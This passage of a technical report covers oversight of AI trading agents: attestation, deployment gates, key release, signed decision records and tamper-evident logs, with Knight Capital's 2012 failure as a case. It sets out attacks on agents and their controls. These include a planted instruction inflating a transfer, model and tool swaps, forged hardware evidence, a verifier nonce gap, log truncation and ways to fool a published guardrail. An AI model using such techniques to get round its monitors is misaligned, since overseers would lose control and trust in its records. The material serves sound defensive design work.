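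The broker could host the agent itself, but the fund would then depend on the hardware to keep its prompt and strategy secret from a broker with physical access. A neutral host would suit both sides better. Putting the fund's own server in a neutral data centre isn't enough if the fund's technicians can still open the case.

Locks, seals and cameras can make an attack harder, but they have to protect the machine for its whole life. De Meulemeester and colleagues say somebody can install their board in minutes, after which the attack needs only software. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government-compelled access as possible ways to gain physical access to the machine.

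According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD has announced specialised Versal chips with sensors that detect physical attacks and prevent the chip from starting. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD says that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. The sensors protect the back of the chip, so a similar shield on a server processor probably wouldn't detect an interposer on the memory bus outside it.

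The broker could also ask for matching evidence from two manufacturers, for example by having both an Intel machine and an AMD machine approve each order. A flaw such as Mior would then compromise only one approval. This offers much less protection if the fund owns both machines, because TEE.fail and DDRop affected both manufacturers' processors. Nvidia's evidence doesn't provide an independent check on the processor either, because Chuang and colleagues could borrow it from another computer.

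### Depending on the manufacturer

All hardware evidence depends on a manufacturer's signing keys. Chuang and colleagues report that SGX and TDX both rely on a single Intel-signed component for attestation, so the key they extracted from it compromised both. A manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a leaked key, and verifiers must then reject evidence signed with it. But the manufacturer first has to learn of the leak, and a fund that had extracted a key from its own server would be unlikely to report it. If a manufacturer instead withdrew trust from a whole family of processors, every fund using them, including honest ones, could lose its approval at once, perhaps in the middle of a trading day.

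A security update to firmware can change a machine's measurements, so the verifier needs the new reference value before the fund restarts the machine. If the verifier also accepts the old version during the changeover, a fund that wants to exploit the old flaw can delay the update. But accepting only the new version shuts out honest funds whose server maker hasn't delivered the update yet. One compromise would be to give machines running the old version partial access for a few weeks.

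Manufacturers also retire whole technologies. Intel plans to drop SGX after its Diamond Rapids server processors and to support existing systems into the early 2030s, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware). A fund that runs its policy engine in SGX will have several years to move it, most likely to TDX. The move will require new reference values, and the broker will have to trust more software.

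## Allowing only approved models and configurations to trade

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes because one of its servers was running old software. It lost over $460 million. Attestation can detect that a server is running the wrong software, but it prevents a loss only if a mismatch stops the server from trading.

### The server that missed the update

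The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains the fault. Knight's router, which split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges, still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg.

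In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Its technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but one technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

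Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the trades. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg began running on those too.

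The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit that no program enforced. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits and couldn't block an order. Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that would stop orders automatically. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

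### What two missing controls might have changed

Knight had neither a deployment check nor an enforced limit on totals, so what they would have done is a counterfactual question.

A program that hashed the router software on all eight servers would have found seven identical values and one different one. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have averted the events. But the check would have needed an up-to-date list of reference values. The old software had been approved for years, and if its hash had still been on the list, the eighth server would have passed. That server became dangerous on 1 August, without any change to the server itself, because orders with the reused flag began to arrive.

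If the technicians had updated every server but the new code itself had failed to count trades, all eight hashes would have matched the approved value and the deployment check would have passed. A limit on totals would have stopped the orders in either case. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a firm-wide limit with $100 million of room left would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If Knight had lost the same proportion of this smaller position as it did of the actual one, the loss would have been about $7 million.

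The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This comparison would have been a more specific test than the other two, because a few hundred orders were going in and millions were coming out.

### A deployment gate, step by step

A deployment gate is a series of checks that a new version has to pass before it can trade. The fund in the running example could set one up like this:

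1. An automated system builds the agent and packs it into a container image, a bundle of software with everything it needs to run. The hash of the image is called its digest.
2. Testers run the image in a simulated market and send it orders at and just above each limit.
3. The people responsible sign the digest. This is a natural place for the authorisation that RTS 6 requires.
4. The fund records the reference values and gives them to the verifier.
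5. When a machine tries to start the image, another program checks the signatures and refuses to start an unsigned one.
6. The running machine sends its attestation evidence.
7. A key service releases the broker key only if the evidence matches.

Many firms run containers on Kubernetes, software that manages them across a group of machines called a cluster. An admission controller decides what may start on the cluster, so it can do the signature check. Google Cloud offers a service for this, Binary Authorization, and Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes an open-source one. Both use "attestation" to mean a signed statement about an image, for example that it passed its tests. This kind of attestation involves no hardware evidence.

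People often refer to an image by a tag, such as `fund-agent:latest`, which can later point to a different image. Sigstore's controller converts the tag into a digest, so the image that runs is the one the controller checked.

How strict this check is depends on small configuration choices. If the fund wants signatures from both a tester and a risk officer, it needs a separate Sigstore policy for each, because an image has to satisfy every policy that applies to it. If one policy listed both signers, the tester's signature alone would be enough, because an image satisfies a policy when any one of the listed signers has signed it. By default, the controller also ignores any part of the cluster that hasn't opted in.

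Google's service has a "dry run" mode that only logs violations, and somebody could forget to turn it off. According to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*, an image may also start if the service is unavailable or takes too long to respond. That may suit a website that has to stay online, but the fund would not want an unchecked trading agent to start during an outage.

### Releasing the trading key

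Attested key release can cover that gap, because a machine that starts without approval has no key to trade with. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes a rule that lets software use a stored key only if it presents valid evidence containing a particular image hash. The rule covers decryption and key generation but not signing, so the fund would store its broker key encrypted and the enclave would ask AWS to decrypt it. AWS has since extended similar conditions to ordinary rented servers that have its version of a TPM.

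The key also has to be protected in transit. In Microsoft's version, the evidence includes the protected machine's public key. Microsoft's key service encrypts the released key with that public key, so software that relays the reply can't read it.

A key-release rule protects the fund only against changes the rule checks for. Microsoft's sample rule for AMD machines requires genuine SEV-SNP hardware and a compliant virtual machine, but it doesn't check which application is running. An agent with an edited prompt would get the key if it ran on the permitted machine. One of Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* checks who signed the software. The fund doesn't have to change that rule with every release, but older signed versions also pass the check.

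Even an exact image hash doesn't cover the settings that operators can pass to a container when they start it. If the fund's program read its order cap from such a setting, someone could raise the cap to $10 million without changing the approved hash. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists tests for this, including whether anyone has overridden the start-up command or settings. A rule can also test the machine's project and location and whether it runs the debug version of Google's system image.

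The table compares four possible rules, assuming that the prompt is inside the image and some settings come from outside it.

| What the key rule tests | Unsigned build with an edited prompt | Older signed build | Approved build with changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Gets the key | Gets the key | Gets the key |
| Hardware and signer | Refused | Gets the key | Gets the key |
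| Hardware and exact image | Refused | Refused | Gets the key |
| Hardware, exact image and settings | Refused | Refused | Refused |

One party can approve the software that another party runs. In a Google walkthrough with two fictional banks, one bank writes and operates a program, while the other audits the code, signs the image and sets the rule that protects its own customers' data. A broker could similarly act as the auditor for a fund and issue a trading key only to builds it had reviewed, which would stop the fund from choosing its own reference values.

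These products were not designed specifically for agents. IBM Research writes in the abstract of a talk for the 2026 Eurocrypt conference that a smooth way to use protected hardware for fast-changing agents has so far been "elusive".

### A deployment rule for the fund

Suppose the fund approves a new build for three months from Monday, 30 November 2026, and wants a $100,000 order cap for the first week. In Cedar, the rule could look like this, with the hash shortened:

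```
@id("purchase-by-approved-build")
permit (
    principal == Agent::"fund-agent",
    action == Action::"buy",
    resource in ShareList::"permitted"
)
when {
    // Approved build, permitted environment
    context.build == "sha256:7c1e..." &&
    context.environment == "production" &&

    // Start and expiry of the approval
    context.now >= datetime("2026-11-30") &&
    context.now < datetime("2027-03-01") &&

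    // Order cap, lower until 7 December
    context.order_value > 0 &&
    context.order_value <= 1000000 &&
    (context.order_value <= 100000 ||
     context.now >= datetime("2026-12-07")) &&

    // Exposure cap
    context.exposure + context.order_value <= 5000000
};
```

If exposure is $4.2 million before each purchase, the engine gives these answers:

| Date | Build | Purchase of a permitted share | Decision |
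|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Approved | $80,000 | Allow |
| 1 December | Approved | $300,000 | Deny, because of the first-week cap |
| 8 December | Approved | $300,000 | Allow |
| 8 December | Edited prompt | $300,000 | Deny, because the build is different |
| 2 March | Approved | $300,000 | Deny, because the approval has expired |

The gateway must take the build and environment from the verifier's signed result and the time from its own clock, not from the agent. The fund must also delete its earlier `permit` policy for purchases. Cedar needs only one matching permit, so the old policy would keep allowing purchases by any build after the new policy expired.

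The fund's measurements include the policy file, but a file can't contain its own hash, because writing the hash into the file changes it. The value in this rule should therefore cover only the other five components, and the key service should check the policy file.

The lower order cap limits exposure less than it seems to, because eight purchases of $100,000 would use up all the room under the exposure cap, perhaps within a second. A temporary exposure cap of $4.4 million would be more effective, since the new build could then add only $200,000. The trial also has to include the kind of trading the new build is for. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the exchange programme didn't start until 1 August, so the staged installation didn't test the code on live orders of the new kind.

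When an approval expires, a separate rule should still allow the agent to sell. Otherwise the fund could be stuck with its positions because somebody forgot to renew the approval.

### Changes that a hash may miss

Hashing an agent's files detects only some of the changes that can alter how it trades.

| Change | Does a hash detect it? |
|---|---|
| The provider updates a hosted model | No, because the fund can't measure the provider's weights |
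| Someone edits the prompt | Yes, if the fund measures the prompt that the program really uses |
| A supplier adds a tool or rewords its description | Yes, if the fund measures the definitions |
| A supplier changes what an existing tool does | No, if the tool runs on the supplier's machine and its definition stays the same |
| The agent saves notes for later sessions | Yes, but the hash changes every time, so a mismatch says little |
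| Several agents share one credential | No, because this needn't change any agent's files |

For a **hosted model**, the fund can test behaviour instead. Each morning it could give the model 200 recorded market situations and count how often the model decides to buy. If the approved version buys in about 60 of them, chance alone will rarely move the count by more than 13. A count of 90 would be good reason to stop and investigate, while a count of 65 could easily be chance. The test could also miss a change that affects only rare situations.

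New tools are easier to handle because the gateway can refuse any tool that isn't on its list until somebody approves it. But if a supplier changes how an existing tool works, the fund may find out only from strange results.

The danger with **memory** is that it can gradually change how an agent trades. An agent might save the note "Waiting for a 2% fall missed a rally, so buy earlier" and trade differently the next day, with all six measured components unchanged. The fund could restore an approved set of notes every morning, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the fund keeps the notes, it should repeat its tests with them loaded, because tests run with an empty memory don't cover the agent that is now trading.

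Each agent should have its own identity, linked to its own attestation evidence. If three agents share one broker key and someone edits one agent's prompt, the broker can't tell which orders came from that agent, and cancelling the key stops all three.

### Checking the model, tools and prompt before each run

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a design in which each agent has its own signing key and an identifier that is a hash of the matching public key. Before the agent's model runs, a program outside the model checks that the model and the code of a web-search tool match the approved versions, and that the hash of the system prompt matches a recorded value. If any check fails, the agent doesn't run.

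The researchers simulated eight organisations whose agents handle student records, and used two of them for the attacks. They tried each attack up to 75 times, across five models. The table shows how often the attacks were stopped. Without the check, only the model's own refusal could stop an attack.

| Attack | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
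| Replacing the tool with a harmful version | 81% | 100% |
| Adding a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The replaced model is the most informative case because the substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the job and nothing in its behavior revealed the swap. The perfect scores are not very surprising, since a program that compares two different values will always find that they differ. As expected, the check didn't reduce prompt injection.

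The experiment also used no signed hardware evidence. Everything ran in one process, and the program compared values it could read directly. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that someone who controls the host can defeat such a check. The check identified the tool only by its module and function name, so a harmful edit inside the same function would probably have passed. It ran only once, when a request arrived, and didn't check other agents that the request reached later.

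The researchers have separately released software in which the calling agent's machine signs a report in the EAT format. The test results don't come from that software. A compromised machine could still send a false report, and the software relies on approved values that the caller's own organisation supplies. The checks in the simulated version were fast, taking about 174 microseconds per request, mostly to verify signatures.

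### Withdrawing an approval

A signature on a build stays valid even if the signer later withdraws approval. If the fund discovers a fault in a signed build, it has to remove that build's reference value from every verifier and key service. A rule that checks only who signed the build also needs a list of withdrawn versions.

This still doesn't recover a key that the faulty build already holds in memory. The fund also has to cancel the key at the broker, or use keys that expire within, say, an hour. Attestation tokens can also outlast the state they describe. Microsoft's are valid for eight hours, so a machine that is tampered with an hour after obtaining one may be able to present it for another seven. Admission checks have a similar gap because they run when an image starts. Google Cloud's *Use the simple signing attestation check* describes a feature, still in preview, that checks images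 already running.

Automatic expiry doesn't depend on anyone acting, but it can stop an agent at a bad moment. Google Cloud labels each version of its protected system image "LATEST" for about a month. If a key rule requires that label, a program that runs longer than that can fail attestation the next time its token is renewed. Google recommends the "STABLE" label, which lasts about six months, though it may withdraw the label early if it discovers a critical vulnerability.

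### Rollbacks and urgent fixes

After a bad update, a safe rollback restores a combination of versions that the fund has tested together, including the programs that send orders to the faulty one. Restoring only the faulty program's previous version can go wrong, as it did at Knight. The old router software had worked for years, but not with orders that carried the reused flag.

Attackers can also use rollbacks, by reinstalling an old signed build with a known weakness. The fund can number its releases and have the key service refuse any release numbered below the current minimum. To roll back deliberately, the fund would sign the old build again under a new, higher number, so someone has to decide that the old build is still safe.

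Strict approval can also delay an urgent fix. Suppose the fund finds at 11:00 that its agent misreads prices after a share split, and a corrected build needs six hours of tests and two signatures. Running the faulty agent all day would be worse than a short interruption, so the fund should be able to stop it without anyone's approval. The fund might also want to install the fix before approval is complete.

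Google's service allows this through an override called "breakglass". If someone adds a label to the instructions for starting the container, the image starts without passing the policy, and the audit log records the override. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* notes that an older form of the label still works, so a fund restricting the override has to restrict both forms. The override doesn't affect a separate key service, so the emergency build would start but couldn't trade until somebody added its reference value to that service. The fund could reserve that step for a risk officer and set the new value to expire the same evening.

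A change that only tightens the limits could be approved more quickly. If the fund wants to cut its order cap from $1 million to $50,000 until the fix is ready, a solver can confirm within seconds that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused, and one person's approval may then be enough. This quicker process should apply only to limits on purchases, because blocking sales or hedges also tightens the policy but could stop the fund from reducing a position when it urgently needs to.

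## Proving that a policy was applied to a particular order

On 8 December the fund's agent orders 12,000 shares at no more than $50 each. A year later, a supervisor asks the fund to prove that its policy allowed this order. The fund can produce attestation evidence from the morning of 8 December that matches the approved build, and a decision record marked "allow". But nothing links the evidence to the record, so the supervisor can't tell whether the approved software made that decision.

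### Why each control needs the other

Attestation confirms only which policy file is running, so if the risk officer signs a file with the order cap mistyped as $10 million, the evidence will still match that file every day.

Even a good policy gives no protection if the machine's operator can alter the policy engine or sign false records. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a signed record of an agent's actions to an aircraft crew's logbook. Attestation is more like the flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

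### The evidence for one order

The fund can link each decision record to the attested software with a signing key that only that software can use. When the gateway starts, it creates a key pair inside the trusted execution environment and includes a hash of the public key in its attestation evidence. It then signs every decision record with the private key. A broker that has checked the evidence once can check thousands of records with the same public key.

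The record for the $600,000 order could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
{
  "record":   1482,
  "previous": "sha256:b81f...",
  "engine":   "sha256:39d0...",
  "policy":   "sha256:a4c2...",
  "order_id": "F-20261208-0417",
  "order":    "BUY 12000 XYZ LIMIT 50.00 USD",
  "exposure": 4200000,
  "source":   "ledger entry 9310",
  "decision": "allow"
}
```

The table follows the evidence from the machine to the trade.

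| Link | What a broker or supervisor can conclude | What it must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested policy engine | Genuine hardware loaded the approved engine, which holds the signing key | The hardware, and that nobody has changed the engine in memory since |
| Policy hash | The engine used this exact version of the policy | That the policy is right |
| Facts | The engine used an exposure of $4.2 million | That the ledger was complete and correct |
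| Decision | Rerunning the policy on these facts gives "allow" | That the checker's own copy of the engine works |
| Signed decision record | The attested software wrote this record, and nobody has altered it | That the fund has handed over every record |
| Order identifier | The decision belongs to this order | That no other order went out without a record |
| Execution report | This many shares traded at this price | The broker's reporting |

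The facts are the hardest part to secure, because an engine can apply a perfect policy to a false exposure figure. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that outside sources sign the facts, so that a third party can check the signatures, rerun the policy and check the log. If the fund's brokers signed statements of its positions, a supervisor would no longer have to rely on the fund's own account of them. The fund would still need its own attested ledger for open orders.

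A supervisor can rerun the policy but usually can't rerun the model to check whether it would propose the same order, because its answers to the same prompt can vary. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models, using the setting that should make their answers most predictable. On average, two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of character positions, compared with 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. The evidence can therefore show that the policy allowed the order, but not that the model had to propose it.

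### Matching the record to the order and the trade

A record of an approved order is useful only if the fund can't attach it to a different order. *CAVA* (2026) points out that the same action can be written in several ways, so an approval should cover the action's meaning rather than its raw text. The gateway can convert "12,000 shares" and "12000.0 shares" into one standard form before it calculates a hash. If someone then changes the order to 21,000 shares, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies.

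The fund could also try to use one approval for two identical purchases. In *ZeroGate* (2026), a signed pass permits one exact action and can be used only once. A broker could enforce the same limit by refusing any order whose identifier it has already received. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes a similar signed token for blockchain transactions. The policy engine would issue the token, and the service that signs transactions would check it.

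The decision record can't show what happened after the order left the gateway. In FIX, a common messaging standard for trading, the sender gives each order an identifier and the broker repeats it in execution reports. If 7,000 shares trade at $50 before the agent cancels the rest, the reports account for $350,000 of the $600,000 that the engine approved. A supervisor should get these reports directly from the broker, since the fund could edit its own copies.

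Execution reports can also control what the agent does next. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* suggests using a signed receipt for one action as a precondition for another. For example, the gateway could allow a currency hedge only for shares that a receipt shows the fund has bought. The agent could then hedge $350,000 of shares, but not the full $600,000.

### Omega

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, combine several of these links in a system called Omega, which they published in December 2025. It runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine on an AMD SEV-SNP processor, with the language model on an Nvidia H100 confidential GPU. The design uses three of the processor's privilege levels:

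- **Monitor.** The most privileged program measures the rest of the software as the machine starts.
- **Platform and orchestrator.** These run the agents, check their requests against the policy and keep the log.
- **Agents and models.** These have the fewest privileges. They can't read the memory of the other levels, and agents have no direct network access.

An agent has to ask the orchestrator whenever it wants to call a tool or contact another agent, so the orchestrator is the enforcement point. In Omega's policy language, the fund's order cap and share list would look roughly like this:

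```
allow_order :- functionIs("buy")
    ∧ isInList(argVal("share"), permitted_shares)
    ∧ le(mul(argVal("quantity"), argVal("max_price")), 1000000)
```

A compiler translates this into Rego, and Open Policy Agent evaluates it outside the agent. The language can compare the values in a tool call, count earlier calls and require the user's approval. None of its published conditions looks up an account's positions, so the fund would have to add one that does to enforce its exposure cap.

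Measuring a whole agent for every request would be slow. Omega instead uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation, which measures only what is new:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the monitor. The monitor checks the firmware and platform software against reference values, and the platform checks the GPU's evidence.
2. Before the first request, the user sends a nonce. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of Omega's public key. The user and Omega then set up an encrypted connection.
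3. When someone first uses an application, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy, and keeps the results in protected memory.
4. For each request, Omega measures the input, the user's own policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in a report to the user.

Omega also logs each agent's tool calls, the policy decisions and the results, and returns the relevant entries with each answer. The user can then use the attestation evidence to check that a genuine copy of Omega wrote those entries.

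Bodea and colleagues checked the attestation protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that analyses mathematical models of security protocols. Their model gives the attacker full control of the network and allows any number of users and sessions. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed the reported result for that user's request, using the required application, model and policy. They also proved that the attacker learns neither the request nor the result.

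The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that Omega connects securely to the registry that supplies the agents and models. Researchers have forged AMD's evidence, and someone who can do this could deceive the user without contradicting the proof. The proof covers only the protocol, not the orchestrator's code or the fund's policy.

### What Omega's tests measured

Bodea and colleagues averaged these attestation times over 100 runs.

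| What Omega attests | Time | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds | When a user first connects |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | On first use |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | On first use |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | For every request |

Attestation therefore takes about 26 seconds for the first request and much less for later ones. A delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades a few times an hour, but it could be too long for one that reacts to fast price changes. For such an agent, the gateway could sign each decision record with its attested key, which takes less than a millisecond.

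Checking the policy took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the 1.67 seconds the model took to respond. Each step of an agent's work took 7% longer on average in Omega than in an ordinary virtual machine and 36% longer than in a container. Each step took 5% to 20% less time than when each agent had its own protected virtual machine. These comparisons exclude the time Omega spends calculating measurements.

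The researchers also tested Omega's policies against five kinds of attack, using simulated tools. Between 90% and 100% of attacks on the model GPT OSS 120B succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. In one test, the user asked the agent to send $125, but planted text contained an instruction to add 1,000 to every transfer. The policy relied on the user to confirm the transfer, so it works only if the user notices that the amount is now $1,125.

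Even when the policies blocked an attack, the user's task often didn't get done. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts with no attack, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policies on. For the weakest of the three models, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%. The published results don't include a test with the policies on and no attack, so they don't show how often the policies would block ordinary work.

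The tested prototype lacked the hardware isolation between privilege levels, which is central to the design, and the monitor's check of the software at startup. The results therefore show that the policies stopped forbidden requests, but not that the policy engine was safe from attack by a hijacked agent. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that the isolation would slow agents by no more than 0.03%.

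They also exclude physical attacks, denial-of-service attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. An operator could still stop the fund from trading by switching Omega off.

### A truthful proof of an ineffective check

A fund may want to keep its agent private but still prove that a check ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by dividing the software in two. A public program containing the guardrail, which checks what the agent does, starts first inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures this program, which then loads the private agent. For each response, the signed evidence contains the public program's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the agent's response.

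The researchers tested this in March 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Responses took 34% longer on average than without the protected hardware. Producing each attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave has to keep the whole system in memory.

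The proofs were sound, but the guardrails made many mistakes. One that looked for unsafe content caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and another that checked facts caught 81% of the false claims. The evidence is valid even when a guardrail misses something, and Jin and colleagues warn against treating it as proof of safety.

They also point out that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and find ways to fool it. In their example, a financial news agent presents a genuine proof while giving users false advice. This is less of a problem for a dollar cap, since reading the code doesn't help anyone get a $1.2 million order past a $1 million limit.

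A private agent that can run commands inside the enclave might still defeat either kind of check by bypassing the public program. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other material that can't run as code. A fund that followed this advice could keep its trading instructions secret while the broker inspected the code that enforces the cap.

### Putting the action record into the hardware's evidence

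Sokolov tested a more direct way to connect a record to a machine, by including the record in what a TPM signs. His "action evidence package" is a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. In the first experiment, the TPM signed a hash of the outcome together with a fresh nonce.

A simple verifier then accepted good evidence, detected a changed model measurement, recognised old evidence and rejected a forged outcome. Detecting the changed model matters most to an auditor, because the action record would still look properly authorised.

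Sokolov's *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (August 2026) repeated the exercise with Project Veraison, a widely used open-source verifier. Veraison accepted the genuine evidence and rejected both an altered outcome and an altered signature. But it also accepted old evidence in a new session, because its method for handling this TPM evidence never compared the fresh nonce it had issued with the one the TPM had signed.

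A one-line change to the code and a short Rego policy fixed the problem. Sokolov concluded from the source code that Veraison's other TPM method also fails to check the nonce, but that its methods for three other kinds of hardware do check it. Before relying on a verifier, a broker can test for this fault by sending it the previous day's evidence.

Both experiments used a software TPM, so they tested the protocol but provided no hardware guarantee. In the second experiment, the outcome's hash went into one of the TPM's registers, and the verifier needed a reference value that already included the expected outcome. That worked for one known outcome, but a fund can't supply reference values for orders its agent hasn't proposed yet. Decision records signed with an attested key avoid this problem.

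### Tools that an agent acquires later

An attested agent can gain new abilities without any change to its program. Suppose the fund's agent starts with tools for fetching prices and placing orders, and then an MCP server it uses adds a tool called `transfer_cash`. The program's measurement still matches, but the agent can now try to move money out of the account. In March 2026, Zhou argued that attested execution alone does not control this kind of change in abilities.

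Zhou's remedy is a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's complete tool list, including each tool's version, code and permissions. Whenever the agent tries to use a credential, a verifier hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. Adding `transfer_cash` changes the hash, so the agent can't use the credential until a person or organisation authorises the new list. The agent's conversations and notes don't affect the hash, because they influence what it does but don't give it new tools.

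The verifier needs an accurate list of tools, so in the fund's case the gateway should compile it. For tools with secret code, the hash covers only a public description such as the name, version and interface, so it misses the same supplier changes that the fund's own measurements miss. A tool that runs arbitrary code is another weak point, because the agent can use it to do almost anything without changing the tool's entry in the list.

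Zhou tested the design on a team of five agents that used Claude. The design detected all seven attacks, including an added tool and a tool with altered code, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. It added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took about a minute. Zhou chose the attacks to cover the framework's requirements, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that nobody anticipated.

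### Logs with missing entries

In the fund's log, each decision record contains a hash of the one before it. If someone edits record 1,482, its hash no longer matches the value in record 1,483. To hide the edit, the fund would have to recalculate and re-sign every later record, which it can't do if the attested software holds the key.

This arrangement, called a hash chain, makes changes to existing records evident but can miss other kinds of tampering:

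- **Removing the end.** If the fund deletes the last 20 records, the remaining chain is still valid.
- **Leaving out an order.** An order that bypasses the gateway never gets a record, so the chain has no gap.
- **Creating two versions.** If someone restores the machine's storage from a noon backup, the software may continue from there and create a different afternoon. Omega's design detects this for its stored data with a counter that can only go up.

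The broker can help detect all three if the gateway sends it the hash of the latest record with every order. The fund then can't remove or replace that record without contradicting the broker's copy of the hash. The hash also covers all earlier records, including those of refused orders that the broker never received. Only records made after the last order lack this protection.

A supervisor can find orders without records by comparing the brokers' order identifiers with the fund's log. This requires data from every broker, since an unrecorded order may have gone through an account that the fund didn't mention. Like SAFR's append-only audit log, the fund's log is complete only if every action reaches it.

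Missing records are especially harmful when several agents work together. For example, one agent might summarise the news for a second agent, which places the trades. If the record of that summary is missing, an auditor can't establish what the second agent received. Zhou shows that the same problem affects every later step in the chain.

In Zhou's design, the sender and receiver both sign each record, so neither can later alter it alone. Zhou assumes that the central operator keeping the log doesn't leave records out. Several organisations could keep the log jointly, or independent monitors could watch a shared one, to avoid relying on that assumption. Adding a record took 0.448 milliseconds in Zhou's tests, and checking a log of 100,000 records took 3.46 seconds.

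### Showing a supervisor the decision but not the strategy

Zhou's log stores only hashes of the messages, because a complete log could reveal how the fund trades. In an investigation, the fund hands over the relevant messages, and the supervisor checks that their hashes match those in the log. A supervisor can often demand the messages anyway, but matching hashes show that the fund hasn't rewritten them.

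A plain hash doesn't hide a short, predictable message. With 500 permitted stocks, 200 likely quantities and 10,000 possible prices, there are only a billion possible orders, and an ordinary graphics card could hash them all within seconds. The fund can prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before hashing it, and revealing the number only to people entitled to read the message.

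The gateway can also hash each field of a decision record separately, together with its own random number, and sign the list of hashes. The fund could then show a supervisor the order, exposure, policy version and decision while hiding the agent's reasons for the trade. The supervisor would know that the hidden field existed when the gateway signed the record and that the fund couldn't change it later.

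Zhou uses BBS+ signatures for agents' certificates. These let an agent reveal some signed details and prove statements about others without revealing them. For example, an agent can prove that its model is on an approved list without naming the model. Checking such a proof took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as checking an ordinary certificate.

A related technique can prove that an order meets a limit without revealing the figures. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a short proof to an agent's action, before it happens, that the action satisfies its constraints. With a suitable kind of proof, the fund could show that its exposure plus $600,000 was at most $5 million while keeping the exposure secret. The proof would also have to link the hidden exposure to a signed position statement, because otherwise the fund could falsely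 enter an exposure of zero.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is a system for supervisors who need to examine an agent without seeing its model weights. Before each task, KNOX lists the regulations that apply, the tool calls it expects and the operating-system functions those tools may use. It blocks any action that doesn't fit the list and records each action and verdict. Several supervisors can check the signed evidence independently. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100.

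KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with regulations such as the EU's data protection law, so a supervisor may not be able to reproduce the result as reliably as a check against a dollar cap. Its fixed sequence of expected tool calls also suits planned tasks better than trading, where the next order may depend on future prices. KNOX does not cover physical attacks, which is a serious gap if the firm under examination owns the server.

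## Delay, outages and stopping an agent

Every check between the fund's agent and the market takes time and can break down. The delay rarely matters, because a language model takes far longer to choose an order than a program takes to check it. Outages are a harder problem, because a gateway that blocks every order during an outage also blocks any sale that would limit the fund's losses.

### How long the checks take

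The fastest trading firms run their logic on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a processor for language models, gives the record as 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) from the last bit of market data to the first bit of the order. The benchmarking firm STAC measured averages of 27.9 to 29.2 nanoseconds for a system from Xilinx and LDA handling 68-byte messages. Neither figure includes a risk check, which *FinHardBench* (2026) places between computing the trading signal and sending the order.

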